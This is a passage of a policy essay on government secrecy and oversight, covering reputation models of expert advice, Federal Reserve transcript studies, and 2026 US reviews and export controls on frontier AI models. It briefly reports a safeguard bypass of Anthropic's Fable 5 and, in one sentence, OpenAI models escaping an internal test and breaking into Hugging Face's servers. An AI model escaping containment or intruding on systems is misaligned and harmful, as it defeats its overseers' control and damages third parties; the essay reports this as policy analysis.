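Whether a company's report must also be kept secret from overseers depends on what they can do to the company. If an overseer can fine the company, or hand the report to someone who can, the company may withhold information from the agency too. An auditor who only checks whether the agency acted on the report is much less of a threat. Informants, unlike companies, can be killed if they are exposed, but an overseer rarely needs their names. A source number on each report would have shown an inspector how much depended on Curveball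 alone.

### The expert who wants to look competent

Officials also want secrecy for their own discussions. In the 1974 Watergate case, the Supreme Court reasoned that people who expect their words to become public may "temper candor with a concern for appearances". Prat showed that an expert who cares about her reputation may ignore good evidence when others can see what she advises.

In his simplest example, recast here as AI testing, half of all models are dangerous and half of all experts are good. A good expert's tests flag every dangerous model, but they also flag half of the safe ones at random. A poor expert's tests flag half of all models at random, whether dangerous or safe. The expert doesn't know which kind she is. Her employers eventually learn whether each model was dangerous, and she wants them to think she is good. If she follows her tests, she will be right 62.5% of the time.

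Suppose first that her employers expect her to follow her tests and can see what she advised:

- If she calls a model dangerous and it is, they raise the chance that she is good from one half to two thirds.
- If she calls it dangerous and it is safe, they leave that chance at one half, because good and poor experts are equally bad at recognising safe models.
- If she calls it safe and it is, they also leave it at one half.
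- If she calls it safe and it is dangerous, they know that she is a poor expert, because a good one would have caught it.

She therefore does better by saying "dangerous" whatever her tests show. But then her advice is right only half the time, and her employers cannot tell whether she is a good expert, since good and poor experts give the same answer.

If her employers can see only whether she was right, and not what she advised, the temptation disappears. They think better of her when she is right, so she does best by following her tests.

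Watching an expert doesn't always do harm. It does in this example because good experts outperform bad ones almost entirely on dangerous models. If good experts gave false alarms on no more than a quarter of safe models, and nothing else changed, the expert would be willing to follow her tests even when watched. Her employers would then be better off watching her, because they would learn more about how good she was.

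A government might publish how a decision turned out, the reasons for it, or who said what beforehand, and Prat's model has different implications for each. Publishing outcomes helps, because in the model only the fear of being proved wrong keeps an expert from giving the advice that looks clever. Publishing what each expert advised can do harm, especially when outcomes stay hidden.

Prat didn't model the publication of reasons separately, but his logic doesn't justify hiding evidence that others can check. If the expert's employers could read her test results, they would judge her by those, and she would gain nothing by contradicting the results. An agency can also publish the reasons for its decision without naming the officials who disagreed.

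Prat concluded that nobody should reveal an action, or the intention to take one, before its consequences are visible. He gave Sweden as an example. Its freedom of information law is the oldest in the world, but it gives citizens no right to information about a decision until officials have carried it out.

### What changed when the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

The best real-world test of the candour argument comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Staff taped its meetings to write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the archives held transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later agreed to publish new ones after a five-year delay. Greenspan had warned that publication would leave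 only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought their words were private with what they said once they knew otherwise.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, examined how often members spoke against Greenspan's proposed interest rate between 1989 and 1997. They found that members were less likely to disagree aloud after 1993, after allowing for the state of the economy and the Fed's inflation forecasts. As a check, they also looked at formal votes, which had always been public, and found that publishing the transcripts had not affected those votes.

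*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) gives the raw counts from the same data. Voting members disagreed aloud in 48 of 325 statements (15%) in 1989–92 and in 27 of 320 (8%) in 1994–97. Dissenting votes fell even more steeply, from 35 to 13. Since the votes were public throughout, something else probably made the committee more agreeable in those years, and it may also explain part of the fall in spoken disagreement.

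Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, suspected the same and pointed out that some of the new members were moderates. They searched every transcript from 1978 to 2007 for words used in reasoning, such as those that introduce evidence or a cause. The share of sentences with such words rose from 14.3% before publication to 18.6% after it, but the rise had begun when Greenspan became chairman in 1987. After controlling for the chairman and economic conditions, they found that publication had no significant effect on how much members reasoned.

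Members may also have prepared better because they knew people would read their words. In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) used software to sort speech into topics and compared newer members with experienced ones. Newcomers have more of a reputation to make, so publication should affect them more, whereas a recession affects what everyone talks about. After 1993, the newcomers used more numbers and covered more topics in the discussion of the economy, which members prepare for in advance. In the less scripted debate on interest rates that followed, they interrupted less, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language. Yet colleagues, especially Greenspan, took up the newcomers' topics more than before. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the gain from preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity.

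None of these measures shows whether the committee chose better interest rates. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) tried to estimate that in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, using 5,570 recommendations made between 1970 and 2008. Publication was associated with a drop in how often members disagreed with the chairman, of about ten percentage points (from 29%) among the Fed's governors and about four points among the presidents of its regional banks. But Iaryczower and colleagues estimated that members' recommendations were right more often overall when the public could eventually read them. Members seem to have suppressed their personal leanings towards high or low rates in order to look competent and unbiased. The benefit of publication came in recessions, while in booms recommendations were better under secrecy. These estimates depend on a statistical model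 of what the right recommendation was, so they are less certain than a count of dissents, but they suggest that a committee can make better decisions even when its members voice less disagreement.

The transcripts also leave out what members said elsewhere. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, recalled a freer exchange of views at a board meeting the day before, which the regional presidents didn't attend. Swank and colleagues argue that publication moves the real debate into such meetings, where fewer people can contribute what they know. They don't think privacy solves the problem, though. In their model, members of a closed committee still want to look united, and will sometimes make the wrong decision because it suggests they all agreed.

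### From a central bank to a security agency

A committee that sets interest rates is only a rough guide to how security officials would behave. Anyone can look up inflation a year after a rate decision, but if officials delay a model's release, nobody may ever learn whether it would have done harm. Since exposing advice is riskier when outcomes are hidden, the candour argument could be stronger for a security agency than for the Fed. But an NSA analyst's promotion depends mainly on superiors who already know what she advised, so keeping her advice from the public doesn't stop her from telling them what they want to hear.

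The Fed was already fairly open. Before 1993 it published its votes and a summary of each meeting, and afterwards it released the transcripts after five years. The studies therefore provide little evidence about broadcasting a meeting live, or about an agency that publishes neither its decision nor its reasons. Debates on interest rates were also unlikely to reveal anything a foreign power could use to attack a water system.

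Secrecy can help officials speak candidly, but unlike its other benefits, this one can be lost even when an overseer has a security clearance. A senator on an intelligence committee can keep a secret and still ruin an official's career over one foolish remark. In Prat's model, an expert distorts her advice when the people who judge her are watching. This is a real argument for keeping overseers out of the room while officials are still debating. But it doesn't justify withholding the test results or the agency's final reasons from them, and it weakens once the outcome is known. If officials approved a model in March and it caused a serious breach in June, an inspector general would have good reason to read the minutes then, without waiting five years.

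In the Watergate tapes case, the Supreme Court accepted that presidents and their advisers need confidentiality to speak candidly, but it did not accept this as a reason to keep the tapes from everyone. It ordered Nixon to hand them over so that a judge could listen in private and decide what the prosecutors should have.

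## Two American decisions of 2026 on frontier models whose grounds were withheld

In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration made two decisions about frontier models and withheld most of the grounds for them. The White House finished rules for reviewing models before release and showed them only to companies it had invited. The Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models without a licence, and Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone. Much of the public account of both decisions comes from leaks or from people with a stake in the outcome.

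### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, less than two weeks after he postponed signing a similar order because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, O'Brien reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary*. The signed order dropped two provisions that, according to The Next Web, were in the May draft: a required 90-day review before release and formal government authority to evaluate frontier models.

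Its text, in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process that works roughly as follows:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. They consult NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and several White House officials.
2. The NSA's director sets the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
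3. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model it is building is above the threshold.
4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, on terms that protect its secrets.
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

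The NSA's director is not required to consult Commerce about the threshold, even though Commerce's testers specialise in measuring models. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides which models pass it, though Ropes & Gray took it to cover individual models. Because the benchmark measures hacking, a model that was dangerously good at designing toxins but poor at hacking would not be covered.

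The order's section on frontier models gives nobody the power to require a licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. But this limit applies only to that section, and the order elsewhere leaves departments' existing legal powers unchanged. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers to require Anthropic to get a licence.

The order classifies the benchmarking process. It neither classifies the voluntary framework, which covers dealings between developers and the government, nor requires its publication, so officials could choose whether to publish it.

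### A framework for invited readers

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and chose not to publish it. Two days later, an official said that something being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*.

Reporters disagree about how much the companies knew by then. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline. On 4 August, hours before officials briefed the industry, Semafor reported that those three companies and Meta had not seen any details. Both reports could be right if the companies had seen an early draft but not the finished text.

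Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies attended the briefing, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). But *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites Semafor's reporting that officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of these conversations. Presumably only a few small firms attended.

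Axios' *Scoop* describes some of the terms, citing people briefed on the meetings. The framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the 30 days, fewer employees than usual could use the model, which would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs. Officials from several offices would review it. The White House also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they meant to release.

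The leaked terms are hard to reconcile with the order, which covers models based on their hacking ability. A developer who knew only the leaks could not tell whether a model that was excellent at hacking but second-rate at everything else would count as state of the art.

The framework leaves out open models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run a copy. It also disclaims any restriction on them after release, which is sensible because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. But for the same reason, a review before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, which its developer can switch off. Officials haven't publicly explained the exclusion. They may have thought that Chinese developers would ignore the framework, so including open models would burden only American developers. Nvidia, whose chief executive champions open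 models, sent staff to the meetings, though nobody has shown that it influenced the exclusion.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing to have the rules published, says in its *Complaint* (2026) that Congress had not seen them either. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was unclear whether any allied government could become a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply.

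| Group | What it knew of the framework in August 2026 | What it knew of the classified threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Companies at the briefing | Officials went through it with them | Whatever officials thought "appropriate" to share |
| Developers who were not invited | Leaks | Probably nothing |
| Congress | Not shown it, according to Protect Democracy | Not public |
| Allied governments | Apparently no more than the press | Not public |
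| The public | Leaks | Nothing |

Legislators had a practical reason to want more information. The order also created a clearinghouse for newly found software flaws, which the White House launched in July as GOLD EAGLE. Companies share information about such flaws partly because a 2015 law protects them from lawsuits for doing so, and this protection was due to expire on 30 September. A senior official warned that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". If Protect Democracy is right, Congress had to decide whether to renew the protection without seeing the programme's terms.

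### Sixty pages, all withheld

Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. It left the benchmark and the threshold out of its request because it was not seeking classified information. A week later, more than 25 organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework, as Stan reported.

The government answered on 30 October. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The article summarises an index of the withheld records, which Protect Democracy posted online. The index lists:

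- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE
- 28 emails and letters, 46 pages in all, that tell AI companies which trusted partners may have early access to a covered model

The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption. That exemption applies only to properly classified information, but the official quoted in August had implied that the framework was unclassified. It may have been classified afterwards. The 2009 executive order on classification allows this even after a member of the public has requested the document, if a senior official takes part personally. Alternatively, some passages may have been classified all along, and the official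 may have been imprecise. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the claim.

The government had a better reason to withhold the names of the trusted partners, which it said came from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. Hackers could also use the names to choose whose accounts to steal. But neither reason justifies hiding the criteria for choosing partners. The emails start on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials picked some of the partners before they had finished writing the rules.

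The White House has since published more about a different arrangement. In September the president and six companies signed a voluntary accord under which the companies monitor themselves, much as they had promised President Biden in 2023, according to Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*. Reuters reported that the White House announced deadlines for the accord in early December. The companies are to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and each aims to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by 31 January 2027. The accord covers the companies' internal practices, not how officials decide which models to review or who gets them first. The framework itself still seems to be unpublished.

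### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, in the second week of June. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards passed risky questions about hacking or biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of security experts and infrastructure firms, according to The Indian Express.

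Within days, Amazon's chief executive told officials that an Amazon researcher had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which might let criminals use the model for cyberattacks. This set off a "frenzied process" inside the administration, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model or letting any foreigner use one, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), which took the figure from a lawsuit by one of Anthropic's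 customers. Both documents are by opponents of the administration.

Lutnick wrote again on 26 June, saying he had decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the controls. The exemption did not cover Fable 5. Mythos 5 therefore came back first, although it had fewer safeguards, probably because the government could choose who used it. On 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls on both models. According to Forlini, it had worked with Anthropic in the meantime to strengthen security, but the changes are not public.

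### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The first letter relied on two legal grounds, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. One of the department's regulations also lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought that public reports of what the models could do gave this concern some factual basis.

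But the department had to stretch both powers. It treated the model itself as controlled technology, though earlier rules had covered only weights or source code. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, though its opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on its website, had advised that using cloud software remotely was not an export. And it applied a rule about particular countries to every foreigner. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

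The department's defenders can reply that export law has covered software and technical data for decades, as Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. A spy may also learn as much from questioning a model all day as from stealing a manual. No court seems to have settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, but the department withdrew the controls a week later.

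### Conflicting accounts of the danger

The public knows more about the order's legal grounds than about the evidence behind it. The National Law Review reported that an official had confirmed the department issued the order, but officials seem never to have published their evidence. Three days after the order, Hoefer noted that even the letter was unpublished and that nearly everything known about it was second-hand.

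Anthropic's account is the most detailed. The company said that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow way round the safeguards, and that it had later reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It said that a demonstration of the technique had found a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. In its view, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, was just as capable. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the danger, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors had recently valued it at $965 billion. But anyone with the report could easily check its main claim by giving GPT-5.5 the same task.

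Some people outside the company agreed with it. According to Hoefer, a security researcher who had seen the underlying work told reporters that it was defensive research, not a "jailbreak". A group of cybersecurity experts also signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order. The researcher's opinion is better evidence than the letter unless its signers had also seen the work, and it isn't clear how many had.

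Another possible explanation for the order is that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and could copy its abilities by studying its answers. This account rests on a single source, and Anthropic said that the government had never raised the issue. If the account is true, the experts who argued about the bypass were debating something other than the government's reason for the order.

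Even people who agreed about what the bypass could do might disagree about the order. Hoefer distinguishes between deciding whether to control a model by how much it adds to what attackers can already do and deciding only by whether it has a dangerous ability. Suppose that in a week a criminal could find 20 serious flaws using Fable 5 and the bypass, 18 using the best rival model, and five with no AI. Fable 5 would then help the criminal find 15 more flaws than with no AI, but only two more than with the rival. An official who makes the second comparison may conclude that blocking Fable 5 alone achieves little.

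Anthropic's defence depends on the comparison with rivals. An official could reply that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, so waiting for proof that it is new may mean acting too late. Both positions are reasonable, but the administration never said which it held. As Hoefer points out, no published standard links a test result to a restriction.

### The request to OpenAI

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced that it would at first release its next models, the GPT-5.6 series, only to a small group of trusted partners. It was limiting the release at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" while the administration worked out a repeatable process. It released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

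Protect Democracy describes this as an informal negotiation, with no public order. An informal request is harder to contest than an order. Legion LegalTech could ask a judge to overturn the letter to Anthropic, but an OpenAI customer who had to wait for GPT-5.6 had nothing similar to challenge. It is also unclear how free OpenAI was to refuse. Two weeks earlier, an order from the same government had taken a competitor's best products off the market. If officials mentioned this when they asked, their request was closer to an order.

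### What more sharing could have changed

Outside readers of a draft framework would almost certainly have asked what "state of the art" meant, and the White House could have clarified it quickly. Security agencies can take comments on drafts, as the NSA, CISA and CAISSI did before publishing their October guidance on AI incidents. Publishing the framework would also have helped smaller developers judge whether to submit a model, and the White House could have done so without revealing any test tasks.

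Publication might also have exposed gaps in the review. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy complains that researchers trying to prevent a repeat cannot know whether the government's review tests for such behaviour. A benchmark of hacking ability may well miss it, since a model's skill at breaking into a network does not show whether it would do so unprompted. But publication would probably not have changed the exclusion of open models if that was a deliberate political choice.

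Officials could have published something even about the classified benchmark. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISSI. It announced the subjects and the general results for about 30 models but withheld test data, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The hacking benchmark may deserve stricter treatment, because its tasks could point attackers to weak spots in real software, but officials could still describe it in similarly general terms.

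Anthropic could have made the most use of the evidence behind the June order, because it controlled the model and was best placed to reproduce the bypass and fix it. If Anthropic's account is accurate, officials gave it an oral summary and a deadline when they could have given it the written report. Publishing the bypass would have taught it to criminals, but the report itself would have threatened no one if only Anthropic's engineers had read it. Officials might still have had to withhold something if their real worry came from intelligence on a Chinese group.

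CAISI, as the testing centre was then called, could have compared Fable 5 with models already on sale. It had studied what the major companies' models could do without their safeguards. Whether anyone asked it to do so for Fable 5 is not public. By then the White House had restricted what the centre could tell the public, according to Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*. Even if CAISI had tested the claim and found it exaggerated, outsiders might not have heard.

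A more thorough outside review would have come too late. After the Hugging Face break-in, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' actions. It took them and OpenAI roughly six weeks, longer than the 18 days of the Anthropic order or the 30 days the framework allows. But a narrow check of whether GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws might have taken a day or two.

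### Separating secrecy from haste, law and the quarrel

Officials may have acted on 12 June without checking more because they were in a hurry, and acting quickly may have been right. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the bypass was dangerous enough to cause $50 million of damage a day, and that switching Fable 5 off would cost its users $5 million a day. Leaving the model on would cost an expected $10 million a day, so officials should have blocked it at once. If a two-day check had cut the chance to 5%, the expected damage would have fallen to $2.5 million a day, less than the cost of the block, and they should have lifted it on 14 June.

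These figures are invented, but they show why the length of the block needs a different justification from the first decision. Officials had no time to test the claim on 12 June, but had plenty by 20 June. The delay was reasonable if they spent that time confirming the danger with tests or working on a difficult repair. If nobody with the right skills could see the report, secrecy was probably to blame for the delay.

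Sharing the evidence with more legislators and researchers would not have settled the legal question of whether using a model is an export. A published rule would have helped more. Mondaq describes one option, a category of export control that the Commerce Department can use for newly identified technology. With such a rule, every developer would have known which abilities worried the government. The framework has a similar legal gap, since the administration has never named a statute that authorises it. It may not need one while companies take part voluntarily, but the request to OpenAI suggests that they are not entirely free to refuse.

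The effect of the administration's earlier quarrel with Anthropic is harder to assess. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk because it insisted on safeguards against the use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In the spring the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations, citing national security and doubts that the company had enough computing power, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. Officials who already distrusted the company may have been quicker to believe the worst about Fable 5. Protect Democracy argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that an administration that had retaliated against AI companies before did not deserve the public's blind trust.

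The quarrel cannot explain everything, because the government also asked OpenAI, with which it had no comparable dispute, to restrict its release. The government gave only Anthropic an order, but this may be because Fable 5 was already on sale when the warning arrived and GPT-5.6 was not. An administration that wanted to punish Anthropic would also probably have kept the controls for longer than 18 days. On the public evidence, haste and weak legal authority contributed to the June order, and the quarrel may have too. Secrecy may have prolonged the order, and it makes the other causes harder to tell apart.

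### The documents that would settle it

Most of the uncertainty comes down to a few documents, some of which may not exist.

| Document | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The seven-page framework, with the date and author of any classification | Whether the rules contain anything that needs protecting, and whether someone classified them only after the request for them |
| The draft order of 24 May, with its legal discussion | What authority officials believed they had |
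| The Amazon researcher's report | Whether the bypass gave attackers anything new |
| Any government test of Fable 5 against rival models, with its date | Whether officials checked the claim before acting, afterwards or never |
| Intelligence reports on Chinese access to Mythos | Whether the dispute about the bypass was beside the point |
| Officials' messages about Anthropic before 12 June | Whether the quarrel influenced them |
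| The reasons recorded for the decisions of 26 and 30 June | Whether the safeguards improved or officials changed their minds |
| Letters and notes of calls with OpenAI | Whether the company could have refused |

Some of these should stay secret for now, especially the intelligence and any details of the bypass that still work. But the Commerce Department's inspector general has the right to read the department's copies, and could check the dates of the tests and the recorded reasons without publishing the rest.

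## Why legislators struggle to use classified information

The Commerce Department's inspector general could check the evidence behind the June order without publishing any of it, but only Congress can change the export law on which the order relied. To change it, legislators have to understand the evidence, persuade colleagues who may not have seen it, and defend their votes to a public that hasn't seen it. Classification makes all of this harder, though legislators also neglect classified evidence they are allowed to read.

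### From the agency to the vote

Suppose NSA testers find that an unreleased model can take over a common type of water pump despite its developer's safeguards, while Congress is considering a bill on AI testing. The law requires the executive branch to inform the two intelligence committees about intelligence activities, but it isn't clear that testing an American company's model counts as one. The bill would probably go to other committees, such as those for commerce or homeland security, which have no similar general right to be informed.

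Classification can keep facts from the legislators who know most about a subject. In April 2006 the House Judiciary Committee questioned the attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, about surveillance without warrants. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he repeatedly replied that the answers were classified and said that only the intelligence committees should handle such matters. The Judiciary Committee's chairman, a Republican like Gonzales, complained that it had been "put in the trash heap". Classification was only part of the problem, since Gonzales also said "I don't know" at least 21 times and refused to discuss the administration's internal deliberations.

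A member of Congress is entitled to classified information by her office and doesn't need a security clearance, but the agency that holds the information still decides whether she needs to know it. If the NSA, for example, agrees to share a finding, she reads it in a guarded room without her phone and normally has to leave any notes there. She can't reread it at home or compare it side by side with a company's published test results. If officials tell her something different six months later, she has to go back to the room to check.

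Legislators normally ask their staff to analyze much of the information they receive. Members of an intelligence committee can use its cleared staff for classified material, but most legislators rely on their own offices, where few people have the right clearance. A House member can usually have two aides cleared to Top Secret, but without access to compartmented information. Senators gained the right to one aide with that access only in the 2020s. A cleared aide may also know nothing about testing AI. Congress closed its own technology assessment office in 1995, so legislators would still lack some of the expertise they need even if every document were public.

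A legislator who wants to change a bill because of a classified finding needs votes from colleagues who haven't read the finding, and she may not be free to tell them about it. In 2011 the House voted to renew the law under which the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The Justice Department had sent both intelligence committees a short paper on the collection for other members to read. The Senate committee passed it on, but the House committee held briefings instead. A representative who missed those briefings could vote for the law without knowing how the NSA was using it.

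The Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in debate, but their own chamber can expel them. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting. A committee can also ask its chamber to publish a secret against the president's wishes, though neither chamber seems ever to have overruled a president in this way. Most members who object to something secret therefore only hint at it. During the 2011 debate on renewing the Patriot Act, Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government interpreted the law. He could not say what the interpretation was, so listeners could not judge whether he was right. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records under that interpretation in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the details.

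### Briefings for eight people

If the president decides that extraordinary circumstances require it, he may tell only eight of the 535 members of Congress about a covert action. They are the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the chairman and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. By most accounts, their briefings are oral, and they cannot bring staff or keep notes. Since 2010, the president has had to give the other members of both intelligence committees a general description of the action and reconsider the restriction after 180 days.

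The law lets presidents limit briefings to a few congressional leaders only for covert action, but administrations have done so in other cases. From 2001 the Bush administration used similarly limited briefings for an NSA programme that intercepted some Americans' international communications without warrants. The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, concluded in 2006 that limiting the briefings in this way appeared inconsistent with the law.

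Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended one such briefing on 17 July 2003 with three other legislators. That day he wrote Vice President Cheney a letter by hand, saying that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and that, because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the programme. He kept a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices so that he could later show he had objected. He released it in December 2005, after *The New York Times* had revealed the programme.

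Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, replied that senators have considerable power over the executive branch and that Rockefeller was feigning helplessness. Roberts had a point, because Rockefeller could have pressed for another briefing or tried to hold up the NSA's funding. But to cut off funding, he would have needed the votes of senators who weren't allowed to know what he was objecting to.

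Events inside the Justice Department suggest that expert help would have mattered. Five inspectors general reported in 2009 that for the programme's first year and a half, the White House let only one lawyer work on it in the office that advises the executive branch on the law. After he left in 2003, his successors found serious factual and legal errors in his opinions. In March 2004 the department refused to certify the programme as lawful, and President Bush changed part of it after senior officials threatened to resign. Rockefeller had been at least as suspicious as those lawyers, but they had the documents, the training and permission to talk to one another.

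Allowing each of the eight leaders one cleared adviser would add little risk if many officials already know about the programme. The case for barring staff is stronger when only a handful of people know. There is no public evidence that anyone has restricted a finding about an AI model to the eight leaders.

### The estimate that few members read

Legislators may not read classified information even when they have access to it. On 1 October 2002, before Congress voted on war with Iraq, the intelligence agencies sent it a 92-page classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Every member could read it in a secure room. *The Washington Post* reported in 2004 that, according to the staff who guarded the copies, no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the five-page summary. The staff's log may have missed some readers, but even with a generous allowance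 for them, most members had not read the whole document when they voted on 10 and 11 October.

Reading the classified version carefully would have taken perhaps three hours. In it, the State Department's intelligence experts argued that there was no good evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. It also included a detailed dispute over whether some aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium or for making rockets. A shorter public version mentioned the dispute over the tubes but left out which agencies disagreed.

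Reading the estimate would not have exposed every mistake. It made a confident claim about the mobile biological weapons factories without showing how heavily that claim depended on Curveball. Legislators could learn more by asking questions. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee and voted against the war, later recalled asking the CIA's director whether anyone working for the United States had independently verified the information, and being told that nobody had.

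Secrecy made the estimate inconvenient to read, since members had to go to a secure room and could share it only with certain aides. But that inconvenience doesn't explain why so few went in the ten days before one of the most important votes of their careers. With an election less than a month away, many had probably already made up their minds. Legislators have little incentive to study secrets, and a more convenient reading room would not change that.

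### Inspection and alarms

Legislators rarely examine even public programmes closely, yet oversight of those programmes often works. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) explained why in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, which distinguished two methods of oversight that they compared to police patrols and fire alarms. In police-patrol oversight, a committee examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to examine an agency's decisions and complain about them, and it investigates when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators who seem to neglect oversight are often relying on fire alarms, which take less of their time and can find more problems.

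Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions a year, of which 20 are seriously wrong. A committee that inspects 50 at random will find, on average, one bad decision a year. If the people harmed by each bad decision have a 50% chance of noticing and complaining, the committee will hear about ten on average. To find ten by inspection alone, it would have to examine 500 decisions.

When an agency makes decisions in secret, the people harmed may not know that anyone made a decision, so they may not know to complain. That leaves the committee with only its one discovery a year. It could find more by examining the riskiest cases, but it would have to ask the agency which those were. Leakers and official whistleblowers can still raise an alarm, at some risk to themselves.

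When officials review AI models in secret, Congress is likely to hear far more about officials who were too strict than about those who were too lenient. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, the company and its customers noticed at once. Lawmakers of both parties were soon demanding to know the legal basis, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But if officials wrongly approve a dangerous model after a secret review, the people it harms can't complain about a review they have never heard of.

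Outside groups can complain about secrecy itself, but it is hard for them to criticize what is kept secret. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to the president in September, advocacy groups objected to a confidential process for reviewing frontier models. Because the framework was unpublished, they could not point to a rule in it that would let a dangerous model through.

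AI companies know some things about the government's use of their products that other outsiders don't, and a few senators have tried to get them to warn Congress about misuse. In March 2026 the senators asked what responsibility the companies would have to do so if the Defense Department used their products unlawfully, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). But a company may not be able to see what the military does with its model on a classified network. It may also hesitate to report a customer that could stop buying from it or declare it a supply chain risk, as had just happened to Anthropic.

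### What Congress heard about AI in 2026

AI companies themselves gave Congress some of the classified briefings it received on AI in 2026. On 23 April, OpenAI and Anthropic separately briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on models that are good at hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). The staff also heard about a memo in which the White House accused China of copying American models on an "industrial scale". OpenAI said it had briefed several other House and Senate committees that week.

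Such briefings were probably the quickest way for the staff to learn what the models could do. But both companies were also trying to sell their models to federal agencies. Because the sessions were classified, a staff member who doubted a claim could not simply check it with an outside specialist.

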